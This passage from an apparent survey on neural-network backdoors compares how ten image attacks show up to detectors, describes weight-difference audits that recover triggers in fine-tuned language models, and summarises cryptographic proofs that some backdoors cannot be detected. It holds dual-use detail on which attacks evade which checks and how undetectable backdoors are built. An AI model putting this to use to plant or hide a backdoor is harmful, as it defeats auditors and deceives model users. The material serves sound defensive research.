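| BadNets | 100% | 94.5% | 6.59 | 3.90 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 93.4% | 6.33 | 10.7 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 94.4% | 9.42 | 8.50 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 94.7% | 3.60 | 2.43 |
| DFBA | 100% | 94.3% | 17.8 | 413 |

DFBA cost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy, but its UCLC was almost three times the clean model's, and its TAC was about 29 times the highest value for any other attack on CIFAR-10. A single channel has to do all the work of detecting the trigger and passing the signal on, so it needs a very strong response. The result was similar in VGG16, another convolutional network, where DFBA's UCLC was 20.7 compared with 7.75 for the clean model. (Its accuracy didn't hold up everywhere. On Tiny-ImageNet it fell from 59.2% to 56.0%.)

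The combined measure barely detected DFBA, which scored 10.2 on CIFAR-10 compared with 16.2 for BadNets, because the published figure is an average over all 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. One channel with a score of 1,000 would raise that average by only about 2. An evaluator looking for a concentrated backdoor should use the maximum channel score as well as the average.

UCLC is little help in detecting most of the other attacks. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four of the attacks with different random seeds, UCLC typically varied by about 17%. If clean models vary as much, values between about 5 and 7 would be normal on CIFAR-10, and both BadNets and WaNet fall in that range. The order of the four attacks by UCLC with one seed also hardly predicted their order with another. An auditor who has only the weights could use UCLC to single out DFBA, but not to reliably identify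 these other backdoors.

On three of the four datasets, Grond's UCLC was between a fifth and two-fifths lower than the clean model's. Tajalli and colleagues treat zero as the ideal value, so Grond counts as stealthy by their standard, but a model that resembles the clean one should score about 6. An auditor with several clean models for comparison should therefore look for unusually low values as well as high ones.

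### Ten attacks in three spaces

Tajalli and colleagues ran all ten attacks on ResNet-18 with four image datasets and repeated part of the work on VGG16 and ViT-Small, an image transformer. Five of the attacks only poison data, four also control the training, and DFBA edits a finished model. The next table gives each attack's average rank in each space, where 0 is the smallest footprint among the attacks tested and 1 is the largest.

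| Attack | Trigger | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | faint second image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | coarser colors | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | faint second image | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | optimized pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
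| Grond | optimized pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack had the smallest footprint in all three spaces, and no family of attacks had a small footprint in all of them. BppAttack had the least visible trigger but one of the largest parameter footprints. Grond was the most balanced, but its trigger was only slightly less conspicuous than average. These are ranks among ten attacks, so they don't show how easy any attack is to detect. Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek, two of the four authors, also helped design Grond, so they have an interest in how it ranks.

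Xu, Koffas and their colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 when they tested 12 attacks against 17 defenses. Attacks designed to hide in the input or the features still created prominent backdoor-related neurons, and defenses that inspect or repair the weights could easily weaken these attacks. The researchers suggest that an attack with an invisible trigger needs more influential features because it changes fewer pixels.

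The linear example supports this explanation, because a trigger a tenth as strong needs ten times the weight for the same effect, unless the attacker can spread that effect over many features.

The measurements only weakly support a general trade-off between input and parameter footprints. The average correlation between input and parameter measures was −0.24, so attacks with smaller input footprints tended to have larger parameter footprints. But when Tajalli and colleagues accounted for repeated tests of the same attack not being independent, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.07. This range includes zero, so ten attacks are too few to establish the trade-off. The study provides stronger evidence that measures from one space agree with each other much more than with measures from another.

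Feature and parameter footprints were somewhat correlated (0.35, interval 0.20 to 0.49), but neither can replace the other. For example, Narcissus and Grond have similar ranks in feature space, but Narcissus's rank in parameter space is twice as high.

The parameter results apply only to convolutional networks, because UCLC and TAC depend on channels that transformers don't have. Feature measures work on transformers too, but they ranked the attacks differently there. The rank correlation (where 1 is the same order) was 0.73 between ResNet-18 and VGG16, but only 0.35 between ResNet-18 and ViT-Small. This is partly because some attacks failed on the transformer, such as BppAttack, whose attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.8% to 3.5%.

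### Weak attacks look quiet

A backdoor that barely works leaves few traces. BppAttack on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, is an extreme case. Tajalli and colleagues trained two models, one with more poisoned data than the other.

| | More poison | Less poison | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 73.6% | 1.0% | – |
| Distance between clean and triggered features | 1.34 | 0.04 | – |
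| TAC | 59.2 | 0.39 | – |
| UCLC | 8.82 | 5.19 | 5.31 |

The second model has practically no backdoor, so it looks far stealthier by every internal measure. A smaller version of the same effect appeared when the researchers retrained WaNet on CIFAR-10 with new random seeds. The attack success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two runs with the lowest rates left smaller internal traces.

To check whether failed attacks had distorted their conclusions, Tajalli and colleagues removed every model with an attack success rate below 60%, which left 61 of 76. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space. The same was true with a threshold of 80%, but only one of the eight Adap-Patch models and one of the eight Grond models met it.

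They therefore trained these two models 14 more times each. All 15 Grond models and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models had an ASR of at least 80%. The silhouette scores for Adap-Patch ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, while the lowest among 28 models with other backdoors was 0.37. So a working backdoor can leave a small trace in one space. (The 28 models came from four attacks, none designed to be quiet in feature or parameter space, so this comparison was an easy one.)

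There is still some trade-off between attack strength and small traces. The model with the smallest feature footprint had an ASR of 41.6%, and the two models that best combined ASR with a small parameter footprint were Grond models with ASRs of 76.6% and 92.9%. Models with an ASR near 100% left larger traces in both feature and parameter space. There was almost no such trade-off in input space, where BppAttack and DFBA combined small triggers with an ASR close to 100%.

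### Reading the trigger from weight differences

TAC and the feature measures help evaluate known attacks, but an auditor normally doesn't know the trigger. Khilar showed that an auditor can recover part of the trigger from the weights of a small fine-tuned language model. The auditor needs the original base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, but doesn't need poisoned examples and never runs the suspect model.

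The method starts by subtracting a trusted model's weights from the suspect's. This gives a difference $\Delta W$ for each matrix. If fine-tuning has taught the model to watch for a certain token, the matrices that read that token should have changed in a way that affects it more than others. For each token $k$, the method computes a salience score, averaged over a group of matrices:

$$\sigma(k) = \text{average of } \|\Delta W\, x_k\|$$

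The vector $x_k$ is the token's internal representation when it reaches those matrices, which the auditor measures on the base model. Using the token's embedding vector instead works less well because each layer changes the representation. In twelve tests where the trace lay beyond the first few layers, using the embedding vector recovered the trigger 8 times, and using the internal representation recovered it all 12 times.

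However, ranking tokens by $\sigma$ is nearly useless, because the tokens with the highest scores are mostly those that score highly in any fine-tune. All fine-tunes of a base model tend to amplify the same directions, which come from the base model rather than the new training data. Khilar computed the scores for two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78.

Khilar's solution is to measure what is normal for each token. The method computes $\sigma(k)$ for the differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes, takes the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$, and converts the suspect's score to

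$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Suppose one token usually scores 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and scores 10.5 in the suspect model. Another usually scores 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and scores 4 in the suspect model. The first token has the higher raw score, but the standardized scores are 0.5 and 10, which correctly rank the second token higher. In a direct test on three backdoored models, ranking tokens by standardized score found the trigger in all three, while ranking by raw score found it in none. The clean fine-tunes did not have to come from the same task.

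Each token's final score is its highest $z$ across the early layers the method reads. The method then discards punctuation and short fragments and returns one token. Khilar counted a success only if that token belonged to the trigger phrase. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so a method that only detected unusual phrases would often return the wrong word.

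Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. It returned a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. SmolLM2's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so chance can't explain the result. But the 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, each trained two or three times, so the test was less varied than the count implies. The method also succeeded in all six Qwen models, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the basic task poorly.

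An auditor can use the same scores to flag a model as suspicious without identifying a trigger, by setting a threshold at the highest score among clean models. For this use, the clean models have to resemble the suspect model. When Khilar tested clean models trained at a different learning rate, two of six exceeded the threshold. Rescaling every weight difference to a size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

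The evidence comes from models with at most half a billion parameters, all trained on one artificial task with one payload. The trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples, and an attacker who poisoned fewer examples would probably leave a weaker trace. Khilar expects the method to do worse on triggers made of common tokens. An attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it during training.

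The method finds a correlate of the backdoor, not its mechanism. The earlier experiments on layers showed that restoring the examined weights to their original values hardly weakened the backdoor. In one Qwen model, the method still ranked a trigger token first even though the backdoor had stopped working. A positive result is therefore evidence of what the fine-tuning data contained, and the auditor still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behavior.

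### What a reference copy adds

Khilar's method depends on clean models from the same family. When the suspect is supposed to be a public model with few or no changes, a single trusted copy can be enough. The Phi-2 backdoor had almost no effect on next-token predictions for eight prompts, but Tanveer found it easily by comparing the weights. For each row $i$ of a matrix, Tanveer's check takes the norm of the change, $d_i$, and computes how unusual it is among the $N$ rows:

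$$z_i = \frac{d_i - \bar d}{s_d}$$

The check flags any row with a score above 3. The highest score in Phi-2 was 226.27.

That number doesn't mean that the change was large. If an attacker changes one row by any amount $d$ and leaves the rest alone, the mean is $d/N$ and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{N-1}/N$, so the changed row has

$$z = \frac{d - d/N}{d\sqrt{N-1}/N} = \sqrt{N-1}$$

Making the change smaller would not lower the score, because the size of the change cancels out. Phi-2's tables of token vectors have 51,200 rows, and the reported maximum score, 226.27, is the square root of one less than that number. The score therefore shows that someone changed only one row of a table. Editing few weights keeps the disturbance to clean behavior low in this case, but it leaves a pattern that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce.

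An edit that barely changes clean activations can be just as visible in the weights. Tanveer's null-space backdoor changed clean activations by only about $8\times10^{-5}$ on a normalized scale, but the highest row score was 31.9, and the entire weight difference was a rank-one matrix.

A reference copy is less informative when the publisher admits to having fine-tuned the model. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the original:

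| Version | Highest row score | Share of parameters in altered matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit with a backdoor | 20.43 | 2.35% |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 14.64 | 87.7% |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.08 | 87.7% |

The check flagged all three. A threshold of 3 is too low for large matrices. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about one row in 740 would exceed it, so a matrix with 3,000 rows would have about four flagged rows by chance. Raising the threshold wouldn't separate the poisoned fine-tune from the harmless one, because their scores are almost the same. Failed attacks also leave marks, as in the altered Qwen2.5-3B, which had a highest score of 105 although its payload never appeared when Tanveer tested it.

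Scores like Khilar's can do more in this situation because they use several clean fine-tunes to measure what is unusual for each token. Khilar also cites an earlier method for BERT that compares embedding tables and divides each word's change by the logarithm of its frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1. This method works for backdoors that change the trigger's vector, but it finds nothing if the attacker leaves the embedding table unchanged, as Khilar did.

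The reference copy also has to be trustworthy. A checksum that comes with a download only shows that the file arrived intact, so the auditor needs a checksum from the original publisher or another independent source. If the reference copy contains the same backdoor, subtracting its weights from the suspect model's won't reveal it.

### Scanning without a known trigger

Tanveer also built a scanner for auditors who know neither the trigger nor the payload and may not have a reference copy. It compares weights if a reference is available, then tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers and measures how they change the model's activations. Finally, it puts the candidate tokens into realistic prompts and searches the output for requests to take actions, such as running a program or downloading a file, without carrying them out.

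| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 models with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner flagged four of the five backdoored models outright, but it marked all 17 clean models as suspicious instead of clearing them. The fifth backdoored model was also marked suspicious, so an owner can't tell from that verdict whether a model has a backdoor. Clean models receive it because rare and special tokens produce unusual activations even without a backdoor.

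The scanner's strongest verdict is more useful because no clean model received it. But the test included only 17 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. Tanveer had also adjusted the rules after seeing results on some of these models, and some of the backdoored models were variants of each other. The figures are therefore better read as development results than as estimates of how the scanner would perform on new models.

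The scanner gives its strongest verdict only when the generated text contains a suspicious action, because harmless fine-tuning can also cause weight anomalies. A backdoor with a different payload may never get that verdict. When Tanveer scanned an edited GPT-2 whose payload was not an action, the verdict was only "suspicious", even though the payload worked and a comparison with the original weights clearly showed the edit. A backdoor that changes review labels would probably get the same verdict as a clean model.

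### Weight analysis on larger models

The largest organized test of such methods was TrojAI, a multi-year program of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). According to IARPA, teams developed detectors on specially designed datasets and posted their results on a public leaderboard. After each round, a separate team analyzed the submissions to find the conditions under which the detectors worked. In the program's final report, which covers both weight analysis and trigger inversion (searching for an input that sets off the backdoor), Reese and 63 co-authors (2026) credit the program with pioneering basic detection methods but also list unsolved problems that need further work.

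Khilar quotes the report as concluding that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and that it gets significantly worse on large, complex architectures. This fits the evidence on Khilar's own method, which has worked on small models with clean fine-tunes for comparison. Nobody has shown that the method works on large models.

Khilar also cites detectors that classify adapters as clean or poisoned from their weights alone. Some separated the two groups perfectly, but one of them needed to train on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In a test of such a detector, the score (1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Thresholds chosen for one model didn't work for another, so an auditor would have to build a new set of reference models for each base model.

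## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

A better method might improve on weight analysis, which works poorly on large models, but cryptographers have proved that no method can detect certain backdoors. Their proofs cover particular kinds of networks and depend on what the auditor can inspect and how much computing the auditor can do.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor. An auditor receives a model from one of the two and has to decide which procedure produced it. The auditor's advantage is

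$$\bigl|\Pr(\text{flags a backdoored model}) - \Pr(\text{flags a clean model})\bigr|$$

A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 58% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every test that runs in a feasible time has a negligible advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones. Formally, the advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the attacker increases a security parameter, such as the length of a key. A statistical guarantee also covers auditors with unlimited computing power. It limits the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test can have. If half of all models have a backdoor and the distance is 0.02, even the best auditor is right at most 51% of the time.

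Black-box undetectability means that an auditor who can only choose inputs and observe outputs cannot detect the backdoor. White-box undetectability also holds against auditors who can read every weight.

Black-box undetectability is stricter than agreement on a reference set, because the auditor can try any input. White-box undetectability only requires the backdoored model to look like the result of an honest training run. The model doesn't have to match one particular clean model, and two honest runs with different random seeds also disagree on some inputs.

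### A trigger that works like a signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many valid ones. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the assumption that these functions exist.

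Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature check to an existing classifier $h$. The new classifier treats part of its input as a message $m$, one bit as a requested label $y$, and some other bits as a signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(m, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (m, y) \\ h(m, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so they get the clean model's output. Someone with the secret key can sign any input and choose its label. The changes can be inconspicuous if the signature is placed in details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount in a loan application.

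A simpler version replaces the signature with $n$ yes-or-no conditions on the input. For any given input, the chance that randomly chosen conditions all hold is $2^{-n}$, or about one in a trillion for 40 conditions. But an observer could learn the conditions from the weights or from enough triggered inputs. Signatures prevent this because the public key in the weights can be used to check a signature but not to create one.

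An auditor would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. Their KL divergence would therefore be zero on every reference set the auditor could assemble. This construction works for any classifier, but it is not white-box undetectable, because an auditor who reads the weights may recognize the signature check. The attacker must also be able to add components to the network.

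Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be converted into a somewhat larger one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss, so a backdoor in it would survive fine-tuning. The conversion adds redundancy so that changing any single weight doesn't affect the output, which makes every gradient zero. But an owner would notice if fine-tuning had no effect on the whole model, and the argument doesn't cover weight decay.

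### Backdoors hidden in random weights

The white-box proofs from 2022 cover much simpler networks. One applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a single hidden layer with random weights $g_i$ and trains only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\bigr)$$

The attacker draws the hidden weights from a distribution that looks random but depends on a secret vector. Adding that vector to an input shifts each $g_i \cdot x$ by about a half plus a whole number. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every cosine term changes sign, which flips the classification.

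To tell these weights from truly random ones, an auditor would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. A similar proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. That proof assumes it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few variables.

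The attacker uses the correct data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who verifies every training step can still receive a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the trainer.

Anyone who sees an input before and after the trigger is added can easily copy these backdoors by subtracting one version from the other to get the secret vector. The backdoors may also give the attacker little power that others lack. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that for the Fourier construction, someone without the secret can efficiently find even stronger manipulated inputs.

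### Pretrained models and statistical guarantees

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the white-box approach to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers whose final layers are fully connected and use ReLU units. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the guarantee is computational and again depends on sparse PCA. They also describe a 2024 extension to some language models. It is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits (programs rewritten to hide how they work).

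Bogdanov and colleagues' own result is statistical. It covers deep networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix $A$ and compresses $n$ values into a smaller number, $m$. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The attacker generates $A$ together with a secret vector $z$ for which $Az$ is almost zero. Then

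$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

so $x$ and $x+z$ get nearly the same output. The attacker can find such a partner for any input but can't choose an arbitrary label for it, so this is a weaker payload than in most backdoor attacks.

The tampering is hard to detect because a random matrix already has many vectors like $z$, though finding one is infeasible. If $N$ is the number of such vectors for a given matrix, the attacker's procedure produces that matrix with a probability proportional to $N$. The total variation distance from honest matrices is therefore at most

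$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2}}$$

If $N$ were the same for every matrix, the distance would be zero. If its standard deviation is 10% of its mean, the ratio is 1.01 and the distance is at most 0.07, so the best auditor is right at most 53.5% of the time.

In general, for a layer that compresses $n$ values to $m$, the distance is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This is about 0.1 when $n$ is 10,000 and $m$ is 100. An efficient test can achieve an advantage of about that size. The guarantee covers auditors with unlimited computing power, but it allows a larger advantage than the 2022 proofs allow efficient auditors.

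| Construction | Networks | Auditor covered | Assumption for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | any classifier | sees outputs, limited computing | one-way functions |
| Random Fourier features | one hidden layer, random weights | reads weights, limited computing | hard lattice problems |
| Random ReLU network | one hidden layer, random weights | reads weights, limited computing | sparse PCA |
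| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | pretrained image classifiers | reads weights, limited computing | sparse PCA |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a fixed random first layer | reads weights, unlimited computing | none |

The last construction still needs a lattice assumption to show that outsiders can't find such pairs of inputs for themselves.

### When a defender can catch the trigger

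A defender may be able to recognize a trigger in use even if inspecting the model reveals nothing. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyze this as a game. The attacker chooses a clean classifier, then receives a trigger drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must produce a backdoored classifier that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean one on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the clean classifier with a random input or the backdoored one with its trigger, and must tell which.

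With unlimited computing, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of classifier can label in every possible way, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender trains several new classifiers on small random samples labeled by the suspect one, and flags the input if most of them disagree with the suspect classifier on it. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the samples rarely include an altered answer, so the new classifiers learn the clean behavior.

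This defender therefore does better when the backdoored and clean models disagree on fewer inputs. The defender's error rate is at most about $15\,d\,\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs on which the two models disagree. For a linear review classifier with 1,000 features, $d$ is about 1,000, so if the models disagree on one review in a million, the defender is wrong at most 1.5% of the time. BERT has 110 million weights. If its VC dimension is at least that large, the formula is useful only when the models disagree on fewer than one input in a billion.

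The same principle explains why distillation on clean text usually removes a backdoor with a rare trigger. But real attackers choose their triggers, and Christiano and colleagues show that if the game let the attacker do the same, defense could be impossible even for very simple classifiers.

(Khilar summarizes this bound and two others as agreeing that detectability scales with how often the model's behavior deviates. In this game, the relationship is inverse, since fewer deviations make defense easier.)

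If an efficient algorithm can learn a type of classifier, an efficient defense exists for that type. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for general circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist.

Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, have an especially fast defense. A backdoor that changes few answers needs a long series of questions to single out its trigger, so the defender can flag any input that takes unusually many questions, without learning what the tree does. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of uniformly random inputs need more than 20 questions.

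Goldwasser and colleagues propose another defense for use at run time, which averages the model's outputs over copies of each input with random noise added. It can neutralize a backdoor without detecting it, but only if the trigger's changes to the input are small compared with the noise.

### Why poisoning can install only learnable triggers

In data poisoning, the model has to learn the trigger from examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns this into a proof. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and suppose that information about $V$ enters training only through the labels of a sample $S$. After training, anyone can use the model to predict $V$:

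$$h_S(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model trained on } S \text{ shows the payload on } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the attack success rate (ASR) is 97% and the false trigger rate is 1%, this rule misses 3% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A defender with a labeled sample of the same size could repeat the training and get an equally accurate rule. Poisoning therefore can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from labeled examples. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key affects the model only through those labels.

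Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to show the payload, and the defender used the same number of labeled examples to fine-tune a separate copy to recognize triggers. In the table, 0.50 is the score expected from guessing. The top two rows give the range across models, and the other rows give averages.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
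|---|---|---|
| Size of one number at a secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum of 16 numbers | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word statistics | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models memorized examples without learning the rule. They classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones.

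The theorem assumes that the defender already has labeled examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get. Kaneko also tried a more realistic setting, using an existing search method to find likely triggers and the backdoored model's own responses as labels. This worked as well as having correct labels when the trigger required one or two particular strings. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

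Hughes, Xing and colleagues had less success recovering triggers from ordinary poisoned language models, even though they assumed that the defender knew the payload. Their best method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Two methods that search for effective prompts never recovered it, but found other phrases that produced the same behavior. A learnable trigger may therefore still be hard to find, and Kaneko's proof doesn't guarantee that a defender can tell whether a model has a backdoor.

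### What the proofs imply for penalties and edits

Most measured attacks rely on training, often with a penalty or a limit on weight changes. Kaneko's definition lets the attacker run the training and covers any data that the attacker can efficiently compute from labeled examples. A KL or anchoring penalty adds only the clean model's outputs on clean inputs, which contain no further information about the trigger. By this reasoning, neither such a penalty nor a limit on weight changes that doesn't depend on the trigger can make the trigger rule cryptographically hard to learn, though both can reduce damage to clean behavior. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who also optimize their training inputs against a secret rule.

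Penalties don't provide black-box undetectability either, because an auditor can test inputs outside the reference set. If the trigger is a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000, an auditor can try every token. There are about $6\times10^{18}$ possible four-token triggers, too many to try one by one, but a faster search might still succeed. Signature backdoors come with a proof that no faster search will succeed, as long as the cryptographic assumption holds.

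Null-space edits and BadEdit calculate weight changes from clean and triggered examples, so Kaneko's argument should cover them too. It doesn't cover edits designed directly from knowledge of the trigger, such as a hand-built path of channels. The signature construction shows that an attacker with direct access to the weights can make a trigger infeasible to find, but writing an ordinary edit by hand doesn't by itself make its trigger infeasible to find.

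Small or localized edits are not white-box undetectable by default, and several were easy to find by comparing the weights with a trusted original. In the random-weight constructions, there is no original to compare against, because the attacker generates the random layer from the start. To prove that an edit is undetectable, an attacker would have to specify an honest procedure that produces similar weights and show that no feasible test can distinguish those weights from the edited ones.
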